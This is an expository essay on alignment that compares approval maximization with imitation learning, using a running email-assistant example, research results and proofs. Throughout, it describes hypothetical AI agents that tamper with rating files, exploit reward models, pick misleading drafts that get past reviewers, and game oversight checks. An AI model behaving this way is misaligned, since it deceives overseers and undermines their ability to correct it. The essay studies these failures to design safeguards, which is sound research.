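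The same ambiguity arises for an approval model. "The overseer approves of this" and "the ratings file shows a high number for this" are equivalent for all ordinary emails, but not for an email that takes over the overseer's computer. A model that had learned the second concept would give that email a high score.

Demski suggests asking people about made-up cases, including some set in imaginary worlds where nobody is labeling anything. The overseer could read a story in which an email corrupts the ratings file to show a 5. He would rate that email 0, and the system would learn from his rating that the number in the story's file isn't what he cares about. People would have to understand the system's picture of the world well enough to judge such cases for this to work in general, and Demski expects that to be a difficult problem in its own right.

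People sometimes act on an imagined person's approval, which gives some reason to think the approach can work in a capable mind. For example, an accountant might admire a scrupulously honest colleague and be proud of being honest himself. He would love to have the colleague's praise and may be certain he could get it by deceit, but he doesn't try, because the colleague he imagines is appalled by the idea. His pride depends on what that imagined colleague thinks of the plan now, not on what the real colleague would think after being fooled.

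In the analogy, the imagined colleague may be stricter or laxer than the real one, and the accountant may never find out. The imagined colleague also has no useful opinion on anything the real one doesn't understand. Similarly, if an AI doing materials science research is considering a technique its overseer has never heard of, its learned model of the overseer's approval is no guide to whether the technique is worth trying.

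Random reviews help with the first problem, but they help least in rare situations. Disagreements also matter more for a maximizer than for the accountant, who considers only a few options. For the second problem, Christiano proposes predicting what the overseer would think with more time and AI assistance. That could let the stand-in evaluate the new technique, but its predictions would then extend much further beyond anything the real overseer has said.

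### Ratings that an action can change

Training has to keep the overseer's present views separate from their future views. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent acts first and receives its rating afterwards, so the action can change the rating. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) shows that this creates an incentive to tamper even if the agent learns from approval of single actions and ignores later rewards.

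Suppose the email assistant can ask for a discount, accept the delay, or change a setting that adds 10 to the next rating the system records. The overseer's approval of these actions is 3, 2, and 0, respectively. Under ordinary training, the assistant changes the setting and receives a recorded rating of 10, so it learns to do so.

The paper's solution is to separate the action the agent takes from the action the overseer rates. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its current policy. It carries out one, asks the overseer to rate the other, and learns only from that rating. If the assistant currently changes the setting 10% of the time, every action it asks about gains 1 point on average.

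| Action | Overseer's approval | Recorded rating, ordinary training | Average recorded rating, decoupled training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for a discount | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Accept the delay | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Change the setting | 0 | 10 | 1 |

Tampering now raises all three ratings equally, so it doesn't affect which action the assistant learns to prefer.

The general proof is short. Write k for the action that the agent asks about, δ(k) for the overseer's approval of it, c for the amount that tampering adds and π(k) for the probability that the policy gives to k. The average training update is proportional to

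E[(δ(k) + c) ∇log π(k)] = E[δ(k) ∇log π(k)] + E[c] · E[∇log π(k)]

where ∇log π(k) is the change to the policy's settings that makes k more probable. The last term splits into two factors because c depends only on the action the agent took, which it drew independently of k. The factor E[∇log π(k)] is always zero, because the probabilities sum to 1 and a policy can't make every action more probable at once. What remains is the update the agent would receive if nobody could tamper.

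The overseer doesn't have to recognize tampering for this to work. In the example, he could have rated the change of setting at 1 or 2 without realizing what it does, and the assistant would still have learned to ask for the discount. This is an advantage over punishing tampering, which requires somebody to notice it.

Uesato and colleagues also ran experiments in REALab, a simulated three-dimensional world designed for studying tampering. Agents trained with standard algorithms learned to tamper, while agents trained with decoupled approval avoided it and still did their task well. However, one version of decoupled approval, based on Q-learning (a method that estimates the value of each action), can learn to tamper if the programmer leaves out a correction for how often the agent asks about each action.

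The result has limits that matter for approval maximizers. The experiments didn't test human mistakes, because their approval signal came from a program that accounted correctly for each action's long-term effects. The proof also requires tampering to add the same amount to every rating. Suppose the setting added 10 points only to questions about changing the setting. If the assistant changed the setting a fraction p of the time, that action's recorded rating would average 10p. When p is above 30%, this exceeds the 3 points for the discount request, so training would favor tampering. Without any restriction on tampering, no algorithm can learn reliably, because an agent might replace every rating with the same number.

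Christiano's random reviews similarly protect against tampering by the action under review, because the overseer rates the action before the assistant carries it out. Neither method changes the rating of the contract draft, which involves no tampering.

### Help during review and checks before it

Christiano proposes that other AI systems, about as powerful as the one being judged, help the overseer catch his own mistakes. They could point out a possible misunderstanding, raise the best objections to a proposal or correct an error in his reasoning. The overseer could also moderate an argument between two agents that propose different actions. In the contract example, a rival to the draft's author could show the overseer the problem just by quoting the contract.

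This help would also affect emails the overseer never reviews. If the assistant expects a rival to expose false claims during review, it has a reason to leave them out of every email it sends. A few intensive reviews could therefore improve a million ordinary decisions, as long as the assistant accurately predicts their results.

The critics doubt that checking a proposal is easier than making one when the proposer knows how the checking works. Suppose the helpers expose 90% of misleading drafts. If the assistant can write 50 different misleading drafts, and each has an independent 10% chance of surviving, there is a 99.5% chance that at least one survives. An assistant that can predict which draft will survive will send it. So a high success rate against ordinary false claims doesn't show how well the helpers would do against claims an agent selected to get past them.

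A rival agent may do better than a fixed checker, because it can search for flaws as hard as the assistant searches for persuasive drafts. But a rival that maximizes the overseer's approval would choose a convincing objection over a correct one, and it might persuade him to reject the collection draft. Help from AI systems makes the overseer harder to fool only if honest objections are easier to defend than dishonest ones. That is plausible for the contract clause, which anyone can look up, but much less clear for a forecast about the next ten years.

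Some failures would happen too quickly for this help to matter. For example, opening a draft might give the assistant control of the overseer's computer before an adviser could warn him. Christiano therefore suggests using slightly weaker AI systems beforehand to find and fix problems in the approval process. They might discover that the overseer's email program runs code hidden in attachments, and he could then read all drafts as plain text.

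Weaker systems should be easier to trust, but they may miss an attack that only a stronger system could devise. Developers would also have to repeat the exercise for every new generation of AI. If each round had an independent 1% chance of missing a fatal flaw, the chance of missing at least one over twenty rounds would be 18%. The plain-text rule is more reliable than that figure suggests because it blocks every attack that relies on attachments, including attacks nobody has thought of, but it doesn't protect against persuasive text.

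### Approval for thoughts

Christiano's remaining reply addresses the agent's motive for fooling its overseer. If possible, he writes, the agent's internal workings should also follow the overseer's approval. At each step of its thinking, the agent would do what the overseer would most approve of. The overseer would try not to approve of a step that searches for ways to fool him, even if that step would lead to a higher rating for the final action.

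An assistant that worked this way might never begin the search that leads to the contract draft. It could still write a false claim by accident, by confusing two contracts, for example. But it wouldn't exploit an overseer who was unlikely to check by inventing a clause, so its errors would be more like those of the boy who wants to work hard.

Rating the thoughts is difficult because there are far too many for a person to rate, and in most AI systems they take a form that nobody can easily read. A learned model would have to do nearly all of the rating, and the agent would then take the highest-rated step each time, which would replace one large maximizer with many small ones. Christiano accepts that the process has to end somewhere and suggests that it could end with routines weaker than the overseer, for which this sort of exploitation is a smaller and more familiar problem.

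Small steps leave less room for persuasion, but a harmful search may look harmless when judged one step at a time. For example, the assistant could recall which emails the overseer approved fastest, note what they had in common, and write another like them. Each step is reasonable on its own, but together they select for emails that the overseer approves without checking. He would have to judge longer stretches of thought to see the pattern and object to it, which would lose some of the benefit of small steps.

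Christiano writes in *In defense of maximization* that he has no credible concrete scenario in which maximizing approval seems especially problematic, and he thinks the safeguards could plausibly be enough. But he would be more comfortable with systems that didn't use their ingenuity to exploit their users. He sees this as room for improvement, not a reason to give up on the approach.

In his view, the biggest open question is whether approval can organize an AI's internal behavior. His position is therefore less secure than the number of safeguards suggests, because the one he is least sure about, approval for thoughts, is the only one that would stop an agent from looking for ways to fool the overseer. The others, which are rating actions, helping the overseer and checking the process in advance, make it harder for the agent to succeed.

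### Search during training and search in use

All of this assumes an agent that pursues ratings when it acts, but training a model on ratings doesn't necessarily produce one. If courteous emails get high ratings, the model learns to write courteous emails. It may write them without predicting the overseer's rating or having any information about who the overseer is.

A model can also learn to exploit a reward model in this way. Tiwari and colleagues' language model didn't have to understand its reward model to earn a perfect score with one empty sentence. It only had to produce the sentence occasionally during training, and the updates then made the sentence more common. The search took place during training, and the finished model only repeats the result.

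An agent that searches while it acts can find many more errors. Suppose one draft in a billion has a flaw that makes the approval model rate it above all others. A training run that samples a million drafts has only a 0.1% chance of encountering it. Now suppose the finished assistant considers 1,000 drafts for each email and sends ten million emails. It considers ten billion drafts, so it should encounter the flaw about ten times and send the flawed draft each time.

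A trained model and an agent that searches for highly rated actions also respond differently to correction. If a trained model thanks people too much, a developer can notice this in tests, add examples that discourage it and train the model again. The new model may have picked up another bad habit, but it doesn't search for one between training runs. If the developer corrects the rating of an overrated action the agent has found, the agent moves on to the next most overrated action, possibly the same day.

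A model's outputs often don't show whether it is following a habit or taking the overseer's review into account. Beigi and colleagues' undefended models might have cheated on programming problems out of a habit that training rewarded, or because they had worked out how the tests would score their answers. Developers could learn more by changing what the reviewer can check while keeping the task the same. If the email assistant made false claims about a contract only when it believed the overseer couldn't look at it, that would be strong evidence that it takes his review into account. If it made the same false claims whether or not it believed he could look, a bad habit would be the simpler explanation.

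Training might still turn a model with fixed habits into an agent that pursues ratings. Fixed habits work well when reviewers have similar tastes. But if the model has to please thousands of reviewers who want different things, it should earn higher ratings by predicting what each one will approve of, and training would favor that ability. Predicting approval can be harmless, since an honest assistant also has to know what its user wants. The danger is that a model with this ability can also tell where a reviewer's approval and the user's interests diverge. How often training produces a model that exploits these differences is an empirical question, so we can't answer it from the parable of the two boys.

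A developer can also add a search, such as best-of-N, to a model that has no interest in ratings at all.

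## Why an imitator is expected to propose only human actions

An imitator's prediction of the overseer contains errors, as an approval model does, but sampling an action from the prediction doesn't favor the actions where the prediction is most wrong. A small error in the prediction should therefore produce only a small amount of non-human behavior.

### A bound on non-human behavior

Call everything a system does in the course of one task, together with the replies it receives, an episode. For the email assistant, an episode might be a whole correspondence with the supplier. Let H(x) be the probability of episode x when the overseer handles the task, and I(x) its probability when the imitator does. The total variation distance between the two is

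TV(I, H) = ½ Σₓ |I(x) − H(x)|

If this distance is at most ε, then any set B of episodes has at most ε more probability under the imitator than under the human. The proof takes two lines:

I(B) − H(B) = Σ (I(x) − H(x)), over all x in B

≤ Σ (I(x) − H(x)), over all x with I(x) > H(x), = TV(I, H) ≤ ε

The second line sums over every episode that the imitator produces too often, whether or not it is in B, and leaves out those it produces too rarely, so the sum cannot decrease. This sum equals the total variation distance because both distributions add up to 1, so the total excess equals the total shortfall, and each is half the sum of the absolute differences.

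Suppose the overseer accepts a delay 60% of the time, asks for a discount 30%, cancels 10% and never threatens the supplier. An imitator that accepts 58% of the time, asks for a discount 30%, cancels 11% and threatens the supplier 1% is at a distance of 0.02 from the overseer. For any set of replies, the imitator sends one of them at most 2 percentage points more often than the overseer does.

An accurate approval model gives no comparable guarantee, because a search can turn even a one-in-10,000 error into the most likely choice.

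The bound is relative to the human overseer, so it doesn't rule out bad actions the overseer would take. It is also additive, so it is weak for rare disasters. If the overseer would cause a certain disaster once in a billion episodes and ε is 0.001, the bound allows the imitator to cause it about once in a thousand episodes, a million times as often.

### How close an imitator can get

The bound requires the imitator to be close to the human over whole episodes, which is much harder to achieve than being close on single words. *Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance* (Ji, Ke and colleagues, 2023) proves that the distance between two distributions over whole texts is at most the expected sum of the distances at each token (a word or part of a word), measured along texts from the human source. This holds even when one mistake takes the imitator into situations the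 human never meets. But if the average distance per token is 0.001, the imitator's distribution over 500-token emails may be as far as 0.5 from the human's. Guaranteeing an ε of 0.01 this way would require an average distance of at most 0.00002.

Even copies of the same model can fail that test. Price, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models*, compared two programs for running language models, vLLM and SGLang, using identical weights for a small Qwen model. The programs differ only in implementation details, such as the order of numerical operations. On the main test prompt, the estimated total variation distance between their 500-token outputs was 0.586. About half of this came from texts containing a token missing from one program's list of roughly 20 candidates. Changing only how many texts the programs scored together lowered the estimate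 to 0.363 or 0.423.

If one of these programs were the human and the other the imitator, the theorem would allow a bad outcome to be up to 58.6 percentage points more likely with the imitator than with the human. Nobody would expect an increase that large, because total variation distance counts every difference, including a choice between two harmless synonyms. A small distance is enough for safety but isn't necessary. For long texts, confidence in an imitator has to come from evidence that its deviations are mostly harmless.

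A developer can get such evidence by comparing coarser descriptions, such as whether an email contains a threat. The distance between these never exceeds the distance between full texts, and is usually far smaller. It is easy to estimate for common faults, but a developer would need millions of emails to estimate it for a fault that occurs once in a million.

### Generated faces and the most facelike image

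A dispute about computer-generated faces shows how sampling differs from maximizing. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, questions the claim that an AI with slightly wrong values would create a worthless future. One argument for that claim is that leaving a single component, such as boredom, out of human values could ruin the result. Grace answers that leaving out the nose would ruin a face too, yet image models don't make that mistake. Almost none of the portraits on This Person Does Not Exist, a website of generated faces, are blatantly abnormal. (Grace recalls one exception, a face of neon green goo.)

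Critics objected that if you asked such an AI for the most facelike image possible, the result wouldn't look human. They meant the image that a face classifier scores highest, and they expected it to look grotesque, like the distorted pictures that earlier programs made by maximizing a classifier's output. A defender thought they meant the most probable face, set the random inputs of an image generator to their most probable values, and got an ordinary face. At least one of the critics had not tried maximizing a classifier's score with faces, but Zhang and colleagues got gibberish by maximizing a reward model's score, which is the same effect in text.

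On the favorable reading, the faces show that machine learning can capture a complicated human concept without leaving out anything important. To get a good essay, a developer can sample from the essays people write and use a classifier only to steer towards the good ones. The classifier then never has to classify images or essays that are very unlike the training data.

The critics argue that a face generator has to be accurate only about typical faces, while a score that guides a search has to be accurate about everything the search can reach. An AI that used learned values to choose plans would need such a score, and good generators are little evidence that it would have one. Staying close to typical examples also limits what a generator can produce when a classifier steers it. One critic predicted that a generator trained on images without faces would produce nightmarish faces, or none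 of any quality, if a classifier steered it towards them. People are also nearly perfect judges of faces but not of plans.

On both readings, sampling from a good generator gives ordinary faces. The website's generator is an imitator, so its faces support the case for imitation more directly than they support Grace's conclusion about learned values.

The example also shows that training an imitator can involve a search against a score. The website's generator was trained to fool a classifier that distinguished its images from photographs, and the classifier kept learning too. One participant predicted that if the classifier stopped learning while the generator continued, the generator would start producing strange images. The same could happen in Christiano's scheme for training an imitator, in which a second AI system guesses which reply the human wrote.

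An imitator should also sample from its prediction instead of always choosing the most probable output. The most probable face is ordinary, but the most probable essay may be a single word, or the same word over and over if the program corrects for length. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) calls the repetitive text that such methods produce the "likelihood trap". People regularly write words that aren't the most predictable choice. If the most probable word has a 45% chance at each step, a 20-word passage made only of such words has a chance of about one in nine million.

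### Whether a catastrophic imitator would be detectable

Cohen and Hutter apply this reasoning to human extinction in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. No human has gained total control over humanity, and very few would let everyone die if they had it. An imitator that took control and let everyone die would be an "extremely poor imitation" of any human and easy to tell apart from one. Training pushes an imitator towards being indistinguishable from people, so a sufficiently advanced one should avoid such behavior.

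One objection is that "achieve X in the best possible way" may be a simpler description of human behavior than "achieve X as a human would". An imitator that learned the simpler description might pursue X by seizing all available resources. Cohen and Hutter reply that even very thorough human effort, such as agonizing for hours over the wording of a paper, looks nothing like taking over the world to get the wording right. An imitator also has to account for its whole dataset, and a model in which people act like humans in most contexts but plan optimally in a few special ones would be a cumbersome explanation.

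They make a similar point about fiction. Suppose an imitator continues a story in which a superintelligent machine conquers the world. A human author can describe the conquest in general terms but doesn't know how to carry one out, so a good imitation of the author's writing would contain no working plan either.

The argument is convincing for catastrophes that an imitator would cause often. If a judge sees one episode, equally likely to come from the human or the imitator, the judge can identify the source with probability at most (1 + TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions of episodes. If the imitator caused a catastrophe in 10% of episodes and the human never did, a judge could be right at least 55% of the time. If the imitator did so once in a million episodes, the judge's advantage over guessing would be negligible, and a developer who tested 10,000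 episodes would have only a 1% chance of seeing the catastrophe. For failures that rare, the argument depends on the claim that the simplest explanation of the data is one in which the imitator always behaves like the human, which is plausible but unproved.

Cohen and Hutter's conclusion also applies only to extinction. Many humans have committed fraud, so an assistant that commits fraud could still be imitating a human accurately.

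### What the training loss penalizes

Developers usually train an imitator to make the recorded human actions as probable as possible, and rarely to minimize total variation. The usual method amounts to minimizing KL(H ‖ I), which weights each action by its human probability H(x). An action the human never takes has zero weight, so giving it some probability increases the divergence only by leaving less probability for human actions. The table compares four faulty versions of the email assistant. In each one, the remaining replies keep their human proportions.

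| Fault | KL(human ‖ imitator) | KL(imitator ‖ human) |
|---|---|---|
| Threatens the supplier 0.1% of the time (human: never) | 0.001 nats | infinite |
| Threatens the supplier 10% of the time (human: never) | 0.105 nats | infinite |
| Cancels 0.1% of the time (human: 10%) | 0.37 nats | 0.10 nats |
| Never cancels (human: 10%) | infinite | 0.105 nats |

The usual loss, shown in the first column, gives a better score to an assistant that threatens suppliers in one email out of ten than to one that cancels too rarely. The loss in the second column would rule out threats altogether, but a developer can't compute it from examples, because that requires knowing how likely the human is to do whatever the imitator does.

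The small cost still gives some protection. If the human never does anything in B, and the divergence KL(H ‖ I) over whole episodes is K, then

I(B) ≤ 1 − e^(−K)

This holds because the imitator has only 1 − I(B) of its probability left for everything the human does, which alone makes the divergence at least log(1/(1 − I(B))). If K = 0.001, non-human behavior has a probability of at most 0.1%. But KL divergence adds up over tokens, so an average of 0.01 nats per token over 500 tokens gives K = 5, and the bound rises to 99.3%. The developer can't determine K from the training loss, because the loss also includes the human's own unpredictability, which nobody knows exactly.

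Imitators do assign some probability to outputs that people wouldn't produce. Ji and colleagues argue that language models trained in this way systematically overestimate the probability of corrupted text, such as random word sequences or nearly normal passages with garbled parts. They illustrate this by fitting a single bell curve to data with two separate peaks. Minimizing the usual loss produces a wide curve that covers the empty region between the peaks, while minimizing total variation produces a narrower curve over the larger peak. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* points out that the same spreading allows a model to write valid sentences that nobody has written before. A model that gave no probability to anything outside its training data could only repeat that data.

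*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) also argues that, in an unfamiliar situation, a careful imitator doesn't have enough evidence to rule out many actions the human would never take, so it has to give them some probability. The paper notes that training an imitator typically makes only KL(human ‖ imitator) small, and that the divergence in the other direction can still be infinite. An agent that samples from the imitator will seldom take these actions, but an agent that maximizes reward with a penalty for diverging from the imitator can seek them out.

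A common partial remedy is to drop the least probable tokens before sampling, for example by keeping the most probable ones until their probabilities add up to 95%. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* describes this as a correction for errors in the tail of the distribution. If the same rule is applied to the replies in the table's first row, a 95% cut-off removes the threat and keeps all three human replies. An 85% cut-off also removes cancellation, which the human chooses one time in ten. The cut-off uses only probabilities, so it can't distinguish an inhuman reply from a rare human one.

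Ji and colleagues instead change the training loss so that examples the model finds improbable count for less. In their experiments, this reduced the overestimation of corrupted text without making the output less varied. The method has the same weakness as the cut-off, because a rare example may be a transcription error or the one time the overseer spotted a fraud.

### Asking when the predictions disagree

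*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator designed to underestimate the probability of every action. It keeps a set of plausible models of the human and gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it. With the remaining probability, it asks the human to act.

| | Accept | Discount | Cancel | Threaten | Ask the human |
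|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model of the overseer | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0% | n/a |
| Second model | 50% | 40% | 9% | 1% | n/a |
| Imitator | 50% | 30% | 9% | 0% | 11% |

If the true description of the human is in the set, the imitator never chooses an action by itself more often than the human would, so it never takes an action that the human would never take. The usual training loss does not guarantee this.

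The three researchers prove that requests for help become rare over time. They also simulated a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients, who each quit if they notice a change in the pattern of recommendations. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked for help an average of about 490 times per run, and no client quit.

They also prove that an event which is sufficiently unlikely when the human acts is also unlikely when the imitator acts, but the guarantee is very weak. With three actions, 1,000 steps, a prior probability of 1% for the true model of the human, and a threshold of 0.001 for keeping a model in the set, it does not apply unless the human's own chance of causing the event is below about 10^−840,000. There is also a chance of up to 10% that the true model drops out of the set. The practical value is in the imitator's design, and it depends on the true model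 being among the candidates, which the researchers accept is often unrealistic.

### Imitating someone who searches

People also search for the best option. An overseer might write several replies and send the one he rates highest. A faithful imitator reproduces the results of that search, including his mistakes. This adds little danger when the person is unaided, because people usually compare only a few options.

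The problem grows when the human has powerful help, such as a program that searches a million drafts. A faithful imitator then sends whatever that search finds. The total variation bound still holds, but it only guarantees that the imitator stays close to a human whose actions may be adversarial.

Some alignment researchers propose training a model to imitate a person who can consult copies of the model, and repeating this as the model improves. Perfect imitation would produce the same answers as an enormous tree of people consulting one another. Supporters think this is safer than the equivalent scheme in which each person consults models trained to win that person's approval. They argue that we have some idea of how people behave when they work together, but very little idea of what a model that was perfect at winning approval would do.

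Others reply that the difference is smaller than it looks. People in the tree could divide up a search through arbitrary texts for the one that a judge would rate highest, which would make the tree an approval maximizer. People could be told not to do this, but that might also make the tree much less capable. For example, a tree whose members answered only arithmetic questions would be safe but nearly useless. Developers can restrict approval maximizers too, for instance with automatic checks that discard any answer outside a safe class. One participant would use imitation wherever people can break a problem down without a search and approval maximization elsewhere, but worries that many problems would require the latter.

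If competitive AI systems need to search for highly rated actions anyway, developers will have to fix the weaknesses in the ratings whichever training method they use. Defenders of imitation reply that a human, or a good imitation of one, can search more carefully than a training process. The human knows about the particular situation and can decide how many candidates to consider and which kinds to avoid. A training process applies the same precautions everywhere, and its designer has to choose them in advance.

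The earlier example with one disastrous action in 10,000 shows how much it could help to search less when the ratings are unreliable. Suppose half of all situations contain the disastrous action. Searching through 10,000 candidates every time gives an average true value of about −0.5, and no fixed number of candidates gives more than about 2.7. Someone who could recognize the dangerous situations, and who considered 250 candidates there and 10,000 elsewhere, would average 3.2. The defence is therefore limited by the human's ability to tell when the ratings are unreliable, and the imitator has to learn that caution along with the search.

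### What imitation costs

Imitating a person can be harder than doing the person's job. A simple program can multiply two six-digit numbers correctly, but an imitator of someone who multiplies by hand also has to predict that person's mistakes. An email assistant may be able to write a clear reply but not reproduce the overseer's style, and the training loss penalizes every difference in style.

The human can help by doing the task in a way the AI can copy, but this works only if there is a method both can use. If the human can only walk and the AI can only crawl, the AI won't learn to move by imitating the human, even though it is able to crawl. Explanations may also help. In the game of Go, a student can learn little about a tactic from games in which both players anticipated and avoided it, but commentary that mentions the tactic makes the moves much easier to understand.

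*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) argues that imitation is unlikely to remain competitive, because even a perfect imitator performs only as well as its source, apart from gains in speed and consistency. It also notes that demonstrations have to come from experts, whereas non-experts can often give feedback. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) proposes a cautious agent that learns from a human mentor. It grants that an imitator should mostly act only as the mentor would, but argues for the cautious agent because it might significantly outperform some mentors.

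*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) likewise sees no reason to expect pure imitation to exceed the ability of the people it copies. It suggests predicting what people would do in circumstances that haven't occurred, such as what the overseer would write after ten years of studying contract law. This could produce better answers than any in the training data, but only answers that some conceivable human could give. The method also requires predictions about someone nobody has observed.

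The email assistant shows both kinds of loss. If the original ratings of the three ordinary replies are accurate, the imitator's replies are worth 2.2 on average, compared with 3 for always asking for the discount. Choosing the best of ten imitated drafts raises the average to 2.97. Even then, the imitator would not propose the collection draft, worth 3.5, if nobody in the office would ever have written it.

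## How imitators leave the range of human behavior

An imitator that stays close to its overseer's behavior over whole episodes will seldom do anything the overseer wouldn't. Critics of imitation doubt that training can keep it that close. The demonstrations cover only situations people reached by acting as people do, and once the imitator is acting on its own, its mistakes can lead it into other situations.

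Suppose the email assistant gets an order number wrong, and the supplier writes back about an order that the office never placed. The overseer checks his order numbers, so his demonstrations don't show how to recover from this mistake, and the assistant has to guess at a reply. If that reply is also wrong, the supplier's next email will be even less like those in the demonstrations. After a few rounds, the assistant may be agreeing terms for goods that nobody wants, even though it never searched for misjudged actions. A longer task gives the assistant more chances to make the first mistake. If the critics are right, an imitator will leave the range of human behavior on any task that is long enough.

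### How the cost grows with the length of the task

In 2010, Ross and Bagnell proved an upper bound on the damage. Suppose a task has T steps, each bad step adds a loss of at most 1, and the human always does the same thing in the same situation. Let εₜ be the imitator's error rate at step t in the situations the human gets into, and let ε be the average of εₜ over the T steps.

Until its first mistake, the imitator is in the same situations as the human, so the chance that the first mistake comes at step t is at most εₜ. That mistake can spoil the current step and all later ones, which is never more than T steps. The extra cost is therefore at most

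Σ εₜ · T = T · (ε₁ + … + ε_T) = εT²

The total variation bound gives the same answer, because the imitator departs from the human in at most a fraction εT of episodes, and each departure adds at most T to the loss.

Many mistakes do far less damage than this. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, consider tasks in which the human could take over after any single mistake and limit the added loss to u. The total added loss is then at most uTε, where ε is now the error rate in the situations the imitator gets into. If a mistake sets the imitator back one step and it recovers as well as it does everything else, u is 1.

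The table uses an error rate of ε = 0.1% per step. The third column gives the average number of bad steps if the first mistake spoils every step after it, which is the sum of ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) · (T − t + 1) from t = 1 to T.

| Steps | Bad steps if each mistake costs one step | Bad steps if the first mistake spoils the rest | The bound εT² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
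| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |

Over 100 steps, the same error rate produces about 0.1 bad steps if the imitator can recover and about 5 if it can't. Over 1,000 steps, an imitator that can't recover spends more than a third of the task off course. A developer can't determine from an error rate measured on demonstrations whether the imitator can recover.

Ross and colleagues saw the effect in two video games. In the first, a human steered a kart around a track floating in space, and a simple controller learned to copy the steering from the screen image. The kart kept falling off, and more laps of demonstrations didn't help, because the laps were nearly identical and none showed how to recover from a bad position. In the second game, Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from some distance away. The imitator often got stuck against an obstacle,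 because no demonstration started from that position. Its performance also stopped improving as demonstrations were added. Both imitators were very simple, but the demonstrations would have given a better one no more information about how to get past an obstacle it was already touching.

### When the length of the task stops mattering

The bound εT² takes the error rate per step as given and assumes the worst about how the errors are spread over episodes. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, bounded the chance that the imitator departs from the human at any point in an episode. They studied behavior cloning, which is ordinary supervised learning on recorded demonstrations, with the usual training loss. If the human is deterministic and the total reward for an episode lies between 0 and R, the imitator's average shortfall is, with probability at least 1 −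 δ, no more than

8R · log(2|Π| / δ) / n

where n is the number of complete demonstrations and |Π| is the number of policies the learner chooses between. The number of steps doesn't appear. With a million candidate policies, 10,000 demonstrations, R = 1 and δ = 0.01, the shortfall is at most 0.015, whether the task takes ten steps or ten thousand.

The central step of the proof is to follow either the human or the imitator through an episode and ask at each step what the other would have done. The chance of finding at least one disagreement is the same either way, because the two episodes are identical until the first disagreement. Demonstrations therefore carry information about how often the imitator will leave the human's path.

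The email assistant fails at least one of the result's conditions. Its overseer is not deterministic, because he accepts some delays and refuses others in cases the assistant can't tell apart. For unpredictable experts, the shortfall generally shrinks in proportion to 1/√n instead of 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations. If the loss at every step can also be as high as 1, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with the square of the task's length. The imitator should also use the same network at every step, as language models do, since otherwise the number of candidate policies grows with the length of the task.

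The most doubtful condition is that one of the candidate policies matches the human exactly. Foster and colleagues met this condition in their experiments by using a neural network as the expert and giving the imitator the same architecture. As they lengthened a simulated walking task and an Atari game, the imitator fell short of the expert by about the same amount. On a third task, closing brackets in the right order, the shortfall grew with length, apparently because longer sequences needed a more complicated expert.

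No one can build an email assistant with the same architecture as its overseer, so we can't expect any candidate model to match the overseer exactly. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) show in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that the error again depends on length when no candidate matches the expert. They construct problems in which the best available model has an error of ε² over whole sequences, but ordinary training selects a model whose error is of order ε²T, where T is the number of tokens. Error here is the squared Hellinger distance, another way of comparing distributions. If ε² were 0.0001, the selected model's error for a 500-token email would be 0.05, up to a constant factor. They also prove that no training loss that adds up a loss for each token can avoid this kind of growth in the worst case. Another method avoids it but takes too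 much computation to be practical.

These are worst cases, and nobody knows how close an actual language model comes to them. For text, the theory allows anything from no growth with length to fairly steep growth, depending on how well the model can represent the person.

### Steering wheels and robot arms

Words are discrete, so an imitator can choose exactly the word that the human would have chosen. An imitator that turns a steering wheel will always be off by some fraction of a degree, so the guarantees for discrete actions, which depend on exact matches, don't apply to it.

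Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that an imitator's errors can grow exponentially. If an error grows by 10% at each step, an initial error of 0.001 becomes 13.8 after 100 steps. The result is surprising because it covers stable systems, where the effect of a single disturbance dies away by itself. It applies when the expert is smooth and deterministic and the imitator is a smooth function of the current state, possibly with noise that doesn't depend on the state.

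The proof uses two systems with one expert each. Both systems are stable if left alone, and each expert keeps its own system stable but would destabilize the other. The learner can't tell from the demonstrations which system it is in. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would be a poor imitation of either expert. An imitator that tries to match the demonstrations will destabilize at least one of the systems, where its small errors then compound.

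Simchowitz and colleagues simulated a system of this kind, and ordinary behavior cloning drifted badly. Sending no commands, or random ones, produced larger errors at first, but those errors didn't accumulate, and both methods eventually did better than every learned policy. A nearly perfect imitator of a competent expert can therefore do worse than sending no commands, at least in a system designed to make this happen.

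The theorem does not cover several methods that robotics engineers already use. One is action chunking, in which the imitator chooses several actions at once and carries them all out before observing the situation again. Another is the diffusion policy, which starts from random noise and refines it into an action, so that the amount and kind of randomness can depend on the state. In the simulation, a diffusion policy drifted less than ordinary cloning, and chunks of four or eight actions reduced the drift further. Ordinary cloning can also succeed if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path.

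With chunking, the imitator takes several actions in a row without observing the results. This can help because an imitator that reacts to every small deviation may react wrongly and enlarge it, while a stable system left alone will damp it. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that long enough chunks prevent deviations from growing exponentially if the system is stable without any control.

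If the system isn't stable, no method that learns only from ordinary demonstrations can prevent the error from growing exponentially in the worst case, so the demonstrations have to change. The same paper shows that adding random noise to the expert's actions during recording can be enough, because the data then include small deviations and the expert's corrections. In tests on a simulated running robot, this worked about as well as methods that repeatedly consult the expert. The approach requires an expert who can recover from the disturbances and a task in which such disturbances are acceptable.

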